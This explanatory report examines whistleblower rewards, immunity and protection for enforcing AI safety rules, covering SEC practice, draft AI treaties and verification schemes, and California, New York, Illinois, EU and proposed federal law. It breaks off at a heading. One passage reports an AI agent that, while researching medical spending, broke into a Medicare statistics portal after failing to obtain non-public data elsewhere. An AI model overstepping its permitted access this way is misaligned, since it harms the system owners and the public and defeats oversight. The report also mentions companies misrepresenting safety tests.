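# Whistleblower rewards, legal immunity and protection in the enforcement of AI safety rules

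## What are whistleblower rewards, immunity and protection, and why would AI rules need them?

A whistleblower is a person who gives an authority, an employer or the public information about wrongdoing, usually from inside the organisation where it happens. Authorities in finance, tax, public contracting and shipping have long used information from whistleblowers, and several of them pay for it when it is good. Researchers and legislators have recently proposed similar arrangements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies hold most of the information a regulator would want. The proposals combine rewards, immunity and protection. Each removes a different obstacle to reporting to an authority, so a scheme that offers only one can leave the other obstacles in place. These obstacles affect loyal employees, outsiders and people who took part in the violation, so this report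 uses the broader word "informant".

### What each instrument removes

People who report their employer often suffer for it. Beri and Baker (2026) built a dataset of past whistleblowing cases and found retaliation in 57–67% of them and damage to the whistleblower's career prospects in 43–57%. The true rates may be lower, because the dataset only includes cases that became known, and people who reported quietly and came to no harm probably leave fewer traces. A reward, usually a percentage of the sanction (the money a violator must pay), compensates whistleblowers for this harm but doesn't prevent dismissal or a lawsuit. It can also motivate people who face no retaliation but would otherwise see no reason to take the trouble.

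*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, threats and other harm that follows a report. If a company fires an employee anyway, she can typically seek reinstatement or compensation. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* classes these rules as employment law, which helps explain why they often don't cover contractors and outsiders. The protections are also limited because a court can order a company to take an engineer back but can hardly make other companies in a small industry want to hire her.

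Immunity protects an informant from legal liability, and it comes in two kinds. The first covers the act of disclosing. Most people in technology companies have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a company can sue them for breaking it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the threat of a suit can discourage people from disclosing even if the company would lose. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that companies can use broad agreements to neutralise a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable. The second kind covers the informant's own part in the violation. An engineer who altered a test log on her manager's orders may be the best witness, but she may also be the first person a prosecutor would charge, and permission to break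 her non-disclosure agreement would do little to protect her from that.

American securities law shows how these instruments differ. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prohibits employers from retaliating against whistleblowers. It separately prohibits obstructing a report, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that this second ban applies to anyone, not just employers, but that only the SEC can bring a case under it. The SEC can also pay rewards to some informants who took part in the misconduct, but the payment does not in itself shield them from prosecution.

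### The steps of a reward programme

The SEC's programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is a useful model because the agency documents it closely. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an informant files a tip, meaning a single report of suspected wrongdoing, on the agency's own form and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true. She need not work for the company. Her information must be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. She must also provide it voluntarily, before an authority questions her on the subject. Talking only to a newspaper does not qualify her for an award. If she wants to remain anonymous and still claim an award, a lawyer must file for her. She may report inside the company first if she also goes to the SEC within 120 days.

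Enforcement staff then screen the tip. They favour tips that are specific, credible and timely, such as those that name the people involved or point to internal documents. They pass promising tips to a regional office or a specialist unit. Any investigation is confidential, and the SEC generally will not say whether it has opened one. A tip that arrives during an investigation can still count towards an award if it contributes significantly to the result.

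If the case succeeds, the violator is ordered to pay. Only an action with sanctions above $1 million can lead to an award, and the award is 10–30% of the money the authorities collect, which can be much less than the amount ordered. For example, if the sanction is $50 million and the violator goes bankrupt after paying $20 million, the award is between $2 million and $6 million, instead of the $5 million to $15 million it would have been if the full sanction had been collected.

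The informant has to claim her award. The SEC publishes a Notice of Covered Action on its website for each qualifying case and may alert her as a courtesy, but she is responsible for noticing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), her claim lapses if she doesn't file it within 90 days. Staff make a preliminary determination, and the commissioners decide whether she qualifies and for what percentage. They may weigh her role in the misconduct and any unreasonable delay in reporting it. This process can be slow because staff may have to wait until every appeal in the case is over. The SEC also lists difficult legal questions and missing information from other agencies as causes of delay.

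Few tips lead to an award. According to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the agency received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. Awards come long after tips, so the two numbers cover different groups of people, but the ratio of one award recipient to more than 500 tips gives a fair idea of the odds.

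For AI, the order of the steps matters as much as the percentages. The award comes at the end, so it cannot support a whistleblower who loses her job in the first month. It is also a share of a fine paid for breaking a rule, so someone who reports a dangerous but lawful practice receives no award.

### Why AI rules depend on insiders

Many AI safety laws and proposals focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them by a computing threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. Governments also impose export controls, which restrict sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In AI, these controls mainly concern advanced chips.

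The facts that determine whether a company has followed such rules often leave little trace outside it. A utility can measure how much power a data centre draws, but it cannot tell whether the machines inside are training a model that the company should have declared. Readers of published test results cannot tell which other tests the company ran but left out. If someone steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, the company's security team may be the only people who know.

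Voluntary disclosure fills only part of this gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. On average, developers scored 47% for disclosing their models' risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. Outsiders could not tell whether leading developers had adopted several recommended measures for protecting model weights, including access controls and insider threat detection. These scores are two years old, and practice may have changed since. Even if a company scored perfectly, somebody would still have to check whether its disclosures were true.

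Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of the kind of case that worries them. A company trains a model that beats its competitors, but a routine internal evaluation shows that users could, with some effort, get it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Only employees can compare the public statement with the results. Nothing in the example is technically far-fetched, and Bullock and Arnold doubt that the company's conduct would clearly be illegal.

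Bullock and Arnold expect informants to remain valuable even if regulators have strong inspection powers, because the SEC still depends on tips in one of the most thoroughly regulated markets. They grant that audits, evaluations and incident reports also help, though most of these were not compulsory in the United States when they wrote in mid-2025. Their expectation seems right, because auditors work from the records and people they know to ask for, and an incident report reaches the regulator only if the company decides to send it.

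An incident in Australia shows how long that decision can take. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), but Albanese said that investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the agent entered on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

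The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, at least four weeks before the Australian government knew about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had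 missed the breach.

A reward might not have brought the news sooner. These accounts mention no employee who wanted to report the breach and held back, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed it between June and August. It is also unclear whether the silence broke a rule for which an informant could have claimed a share of a fine. Writing about a different OpenAI incident that month, Fortune (2026) found no US legislation that required the company to disclose such events. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two, but Australia was still considering a reporting duty of its own. Part of the delay also came after OpenAI sent its email, which went unread for about a day and a half. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and a tip from an insider could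 have been delayed in the same way.

### How the subject arose in AI

The debate about AI whistleblowers took its present form in spring 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on 18 May that he was "embarrassed" and that the company would change the agreement, according to TechRepublic.

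On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

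The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that barred risk-related criticism, or withhold vested benefits to punish it. It would set up a verifiably anonymous channel for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism, while taking care to protect trade secrets. Under the last and most far-reaching principle, it would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

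They asked for protection and something close to immunity for disclosing, but not for rewards or for immunity for anyone who had taken part in wrongdoing. Companies could legally decline the principles. Bullock and Arnold say the dispute over the exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that voluntary promises were not enough. In 2025 senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would prohibit retaliation against AI employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has not broken a law.

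## What do proposals for AI treaties and AI regulators offer informants?

The signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted protection from their employers. Protecting informants under an international AI agreement is harder, because the violator may be a government with its own police and prisons. An engineer who reports a secret state project risks her freedom as well as her job, and a foreign authority that wants her information cannot order her government to leave her alone. Treaty proposals therefore often include asylum, which matters less to someone who reports a private company in a country with working courts.

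### Draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ computing operations to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. Article VIII of the draft treaty would require states to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. Each government would decide what is appropriate, and none would have to offer informants a reward, immunity or asylum.

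Miotti's draft treaty defines whistleblowers broadly. They need not work for the developer, and the practice they report can be dangerous without being unlawful. This would help people like the letter's signatories, who worried about risks that no law yet covered. However, the definition only includes people who report to the state where the practice takes place or to a trusted international agency, and the draft only commits states to negotiate about creating an agency to verify the treaty. Until one exists, someone who discovers that her own government is breaking the treaty may qualify only by reporting it to that government. She would not qualify if she went to a foreign embassy instead.

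Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this case directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and monitor AI chips through a joint technical body.

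Article X of the draft protects people who, in good faith, give the coalition or any member state credible information about a past, attempted or planned violation, or about any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. Informants can be employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers or anyone else with material information. The article also protects family members and close associates who helped the informant or are in danger because of the report, so a government could not lawfully retaliate against an engineer by arresting her brother.

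Scher and colleagues would ban some forms of retaliation familiar from employment law, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and loss of benefits. They would also ban harassment, threats and physical violence, as well as measures that only a state can take: criminal prosecution, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. Their proposal would prohibit civil lawsuits against informants and void any non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement that would limit a protected report. Together, these terms come close to full immunity for the act of disclosing.

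The proposals don't clearly give informants immunity for their own part in a violation. Scher and colleagues expect some informants to be people on secret projects who become afraid of what they are helping to build. Under the draft, states would also have to punish banned research severely enough to deter it, and a footnote suggests that states could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A researcher who had worked on such a project could reasonably fear prosecution for that work. The ban on "civil or criminal actions" might cover her, but a prosecutor could argue that the charge was for the research and not for the report.

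The coalition's technical body would run confidential channels, with the option of anonymity, and member states would connect their own channels to them. Revealing an informant's identity without authorisation, or mistreating an informant, would put the offender's state in violation of the agreement. The coalition's Executive Council could respond by demanding more monitoring, calling for sanctions or requiring the state to give up AI hardware. Member states would also have to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit.

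Scher and colleagues justify these terms by pointing to a gap in nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from intelligence that states gave it, and its safeguards encourage internal reporting. But neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards protect an informant from her own government, so any protection depends on that country's domestic law. Scher and colleagues also argue that satellites and intercepted signals may not reveal work inside military facilities, and that a government will be less likely to cheat if it thinks its own staff might report it.

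Two other clauses of Article X could undermine this protection. The first requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this means that if a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the Chinese government would get her report. Her name would be confidential, but if only thirty people knew about the project, the contents might be enough to identify her. The second lets a report trigger a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. Since the council's first members are the United States and China, the accused government could apparently block the inspection.

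The engineer could avoid the first problem by reporting directly to the American government, because Article X also protects reports to individual member states. But she would then look like a spy to her own government.

Another version of the text appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The whistleblower terms in this version's *Article X* are nearly identical, but informants would report to an international agency called the ISIA. A majority of the Executive Council could approve an inspection, and the article has no clause about passing all information to the US and China. Both changes would make the agreement safer for informants from those two countries.

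Both versions promise informants "incentives" as well as protection, but neither specifies a share of fines or any other amount. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could offer money, but warn that others may see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The Executive Council can't fine states, so there is no obvious source of money for rewards. A national regulator could still pay informants from the penalties it imposed on companies, but the draft does not say that it should.

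### What people can reveal that chips cannot

Most plans for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that technical ones can often verify only narrow claims, such as whether a training run stayed below a computing threshold. They argue that whistleblowers and interviews can verify a much wider range of claims, including whether a developer is keeping a loosely defined safety commitment. For example, secure hardware might prove that a company ran an agreed safety test on the right model, but it would take a person to report that managers had told the testers not to try very hard.

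Human sources would also be available sooner. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, but estimate that a data centre that rival states both trust to run evaluations would take one to six years. The whistleblower programmes they describe would guarantee asylum and give people a way to report despite intense state surveillance. They also want international inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

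Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to work, partly because they have strong precedents. The domestic precedents are strong, but the gap that Scher and colleagues found in the nuclear safeguards suggests that the international ones are weaker. A state could write an asylum guarantee within a year, but finding out whether anyone in a closely watched laboratory trusted it would take longer.

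*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining whistleblowers and chip monitoring in a system of six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data chips exchange, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. A full version of each layer should be able to detect violations alone, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

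Different people would witness different violations. If a developer lied about how it had trained or tested a model, the researchers who worked on it might notice. If it used a known data centre for a secret project, the people who manage the computers could notice too. A hidden data centre would involve construction workers, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. Baker and colleagues add that informants could expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. For instance, a hardware expert they interviewed said that several people normally have to approve a change to an existing chip's design.

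There are many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people in data centres and supplier companies. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. With only 20 people, it would be about 18%. People don't decide independently, and a government would pick the 20 for their loyalty, so the true chance with 20 people could be much lower.

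Baker and colleagues set several conditions for a programme that could work against a hostile state. First, informants need a safe way to make contact, and ordinary tools for secure communication don't help someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised. They therefore suggest that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspecting state has secured. Every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long she stayed. The inspectors would also have to check that the right people had come, for example by looking at their publications and testing them on what someone in their job should know.

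Employees also need something to compare with what they know. An engineer who doesn't know that her employer is cheating may still notice that its official declaration misstates how many chips her team used. Baker and colleagues suggest letting her read the relevant declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. The two states would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and what employees may disclose, and would generally exclude copies of models, data or code. These limits make it easier for a government to accept the programme, since its own employees could tell it if inspectors were trying to learn trade secrets.

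Baker and colleagues also list ways to encourage reporting, including training, a workplace culture that supports whistleblowers, asylum and financial rewards. To discourage false accusations, they suggest paying only when someone can confirm the report independently. They present these as options and don't specify how large the rewards should be.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. A state could restrict a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, divide the work so that few people understood it, and watch them all. The visits also depend on the inspected state's cooperation, although a refusal would itself be suspicious. And as AI takes over more engineering work, a secret project will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be needed to lead organisations and maintain data centres, and they mention that AI systems could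 be trained to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential informant.

Nobody has tested this design, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear. The case for including them is that they fail for different reasons from the technical layers. For example, an engineer who designed a hidden flaw into a chip could still report it even if it went undetected by every sensor in a data centre.

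### What past cases suggest for an AI whistleblower office

A programme for domestic rules could look more like the SEC's. Mauricio Baker, who led the six-layer study, and Ethan Beri worked on what such an office should offer. They see uses for it in domestic regulation, international agreements and export controls, where a US bill on chip smuggling would also pay informants. To base their advice on what had motivated real whistleblowers, they drew the 30 cases in their dataset at random from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers.

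Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields for each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Where information was missing, they gave a range. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases fits the description, and the upper figure assumes that all of them do.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. Half of them first raised the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A company can train and release an AI model in less than a year, though that may be a prompt response by the standards of accounting fraud.

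Moral reasons played a part in at least 87% of the cases, and grudges in at least 33%. Money played a part in 27%, and Beri and Baker found only one case in which a financial reward might have been the sole motive. The sample contains little information about what people do when a reward is available, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them.

The most common deterrents were social pressure (47–77%), fear of retaliation (43–83%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). Most of the whistleblowers did suffer retaliation, including harassment in 27–37% of cases, unjust dismissal in 20–30% and death threats in 13–23%. Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies, so physical danger isn't limited to people who expose governments.

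Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. This matters for the design of immunity, because a programme that excluded anyone complicit would have turned these whistleblowers away.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits besides its bias towards well-known cases. It only contains people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how they differed from colleagues who stayed silent or weren't believed. In addition, 73% of the cases took place in the United States. With only 30 cases, a measured share of 60% would be compatible with a true share from about 42% to 78%, even if the sample were representative.

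The findings on anonymity show how much the choice of cases can distort the results. Only four people (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, and all four had given material to journalists or to WikiLeaks. People who report quietly to a regulator rarely become famous, so an AI office can't use the figure to estimate how many of its informants would want to stay anonymous. Beri and Baker don't treat it as a reason to neglect anonymity. The finding on moral motives is more credible, because a separate study they cite found that integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives among pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom stood to gain financially.

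Two of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations are that whistleblowers should receive a large percentage of the sanction and that sanctions should be high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain from breaking the law. Beri and Baker start from the SEC's 10–30% and suggest a higher share for AI, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up for a lower one, because AI companies can gain a great deal by cheating and employees may lose very lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. They would keep the reward below the full sanction, since an informant who received more than the company paid could conspire with it to break the law and split the difference. Their proposal therefore conflicts with fine-insured bounties, which would pay out the whole fine.

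This advice rests more on economic models, experiments and the SEC's record than on the 30 cases. Beri and Baker note that experiments conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives, but they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They also warn against introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once, because companies might use a generous whistleblower programme as an argument against audits. It may be better to start with a few rules and extend the programme gradually.

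Two further recommendations are to ban employers from retaliating, ideally with officials enforcing the ban proactively, and to provide witness protection for people threatened with violence. Another two are to let people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and to require the office to protect their identities with strong cybersecurity. Beri and Baker separately suggest that the United States grant S visas, which are for informants and witnesses, to people who report from abroad. An engineer at a Taiwanese chip factory, for example, might know about a violation of American export controls but have no American employer and no right to live in the United States.

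The other four concern how the office is run. It needs enough staff and money to process tips, because people will stop reporting if nobody acts on them. It should publicize itself through press releases and mandatory training, and build trust by showing that it is effective, perhaps with endorsements from officials and industry leaders. It could also include a body that advises people on whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. This could be particularly useful in AI, where an engineer may not be able to tell whether a model counts as high-risk before anyone has used it.

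None of the ten recommendations offers immunity, even though up to a third of the people in the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. The treaty proposals have a similar gap. Scher and colleagues come closest to offering reward, immunity, protection and relocation together, but they don't define the reward or settle what happens to informants who took part in the wrongdoing.

| Proposal | Reward | Immunity | Protection | Relocation |
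|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | None | None | "Appropriate protections", which each state defines | None |
| Scher and colleagues; *Article X* | "Incentives" of no fixed amount | For disclosing; unclear for the informant's own part | Broad ban on retaliation, including against family; anonymous channels | Asylum, travel documents and secure transit |
| Scher and Thiergart | Not specified | Not specified | Reporting channels that withstand state surveillance | Asylum guarantees |
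| Baker and colleagues | Optional, for confirmed reports | Not specified for the informant's own part; states agree on what employees may disclose | Confidential visits to inspectors | Asylum or refugee status as an option |
| Beri and Baker | Percentage of the sanction, possibly above 30% | None among the ten recommendations | Ban on employer retaliation; anonymity; witness protection | S visas for informants abroad |

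## What does the law give someone who reports an AI developer today?

Current laws offer much less than these proposals. They mostly protect employees from retaliation, and this protection depends on where the employee works, what her job is and whether the danger she reports involves a violation of the law. None of them pays a reward for reporting an AI safety violation or offers relocation.

The last condition causes the most trouble in AI, because legislators have written few rules for it and courts can take years to apply older ones. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing. When Napster launched in 1999, it wasn't clear whether it was legal. By the time courts had decided, new services with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts found those legal. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005.

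A hypothetical example from Bullock and Arnold is a useful test for each law. In it, a company conceals how easily its model could carry out cyberattacks that would cost tens of millions of dollars, and one of its engineers wants to tell the authorities and keep her job.

### California

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. Employers also can't adopt policies that prevent such reports. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, California presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the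 AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), recommends that other legislators copy this rule. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier developers that took effect in January 2026. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

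The engineer would struggle to meet this test because tens of millions of dollars is far less than a billion, and a person would be directing the attacks. LawAI made a similar criticism of an earlier draft. A model that gave terrorists extremely effective advice on conventional explosives could endanger hundreds of people without fitting any of the listed routes.

SB 53 also protects only those employees who report such a danger and whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who learned about a dangerous test result from a colleague might not qualify. The draft that LawAI reviewed would have protected employees and contractors at frontier AI companies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

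SB 53 partly makes up for this narrow definition by creating new duties for developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these duties violates state law, so an employee in any job who reports a violation can rely on section 1102.5. The engineer would have a much stronger case if her company had falsely claimed to follow its own framework than if it had only released a dangerous model.

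Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover her lawyer's fees if she wins.

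The burden of proof matters in these lawsuits. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But her report must concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and many child-safety concerns would involve neither.

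### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower section. Employees there can instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers all industries. It protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

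Illinois has a similar general law, which according to LawAI protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois legislators also passed SB 315, a law on frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that SB 315 requires third-party audits, unlike the laws in California and New York. An employee in Illinois doesn't depend on SB 315 for protection, because the general law already covers activity that is dangerous but legal.

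The engineer would therefore be better off in New York or Illinois than in California. In either of those states, she could report the cyber risk without identifying a law the company had broken or predicting a billion dollars in damage.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former employees, and people who help them report. It also protects people who go public if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent.

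The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but it defines them to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating it. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and mitigate their serious risks. If the engineer's company sells its model in Europe, its weak safeguards could breach the Act. Because the EU makes developers responsible for managing these risks, the directive covers reports of many dangers that would be lawful in the United States.

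In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. For the tool's first eight months, Article 87 of the AI Act, which extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, did not yet apply. During that time, users were protected from retaliation only if what they reported also fell under another EU law that the directive covered, such as one on product safety or privacy.

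Employees outside Europe may still have little protection. The directive works through member states' laws and courts, so an engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would probably find it hard to get a European court to reverse her dismissal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No general federal law in the United States protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead protected whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. LawAI notes that judges sometimes protect other employees whose dismissal would contradict a clear public policy. It is hard to predict when they will, even with a lawyer's help. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would create federal protection for AI whistleblowers. The Office of Senator Chris Coons argued in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce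 AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from reporting to the federal government.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. A reasonable belief would be enough, even if it turned out to be wrong. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress and people inside the company who can address the problem, but not reports to journalists.

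An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows at least three years for a lawsuit, but its procedure for the first complaint comes from an aviation statute with a 90-day deadline. An employee who didn't know this could miss the deadline and lose her claim.

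If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that "back pay" may not include shares she had not yet earned. They cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, so leaving out those shares could exclude around half of what she had lost. They want the bill to mention equity.

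The bill would help the engineer in the hypothetical example because she would not have to identify a violation. However, her company could argue that the safeguards it added were an appropriate response to the danger. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis AIWI published, consider this the wrong test. They say that no comparable federal statute requires a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to work out what the phrase means.

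This criticism is persuasive, although the reasonable-belief standard makes the problem smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The engineer would only have to show that a reasonable person could think the safeguards inadequate, and her colleagues' doubts would help her show this. But she would have to judge this before reporting, when she might not know everything the company had done. Without the phrase, the test would be the same one that has protected federal employees for decades.

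Even without that phrase, Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. An employee who could show that a model had helped plan an attack would be more likely to be protected than one who believed that the company's research would eventually lead to an uncontrollable system.

The bill has made little progress since it was introduced in both chambers on 15 May 2025. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action in the House after that date. In late September 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters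 will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This need not hurt the bill's chances, because it has sponsors from both parties.

### The Great American AI Act

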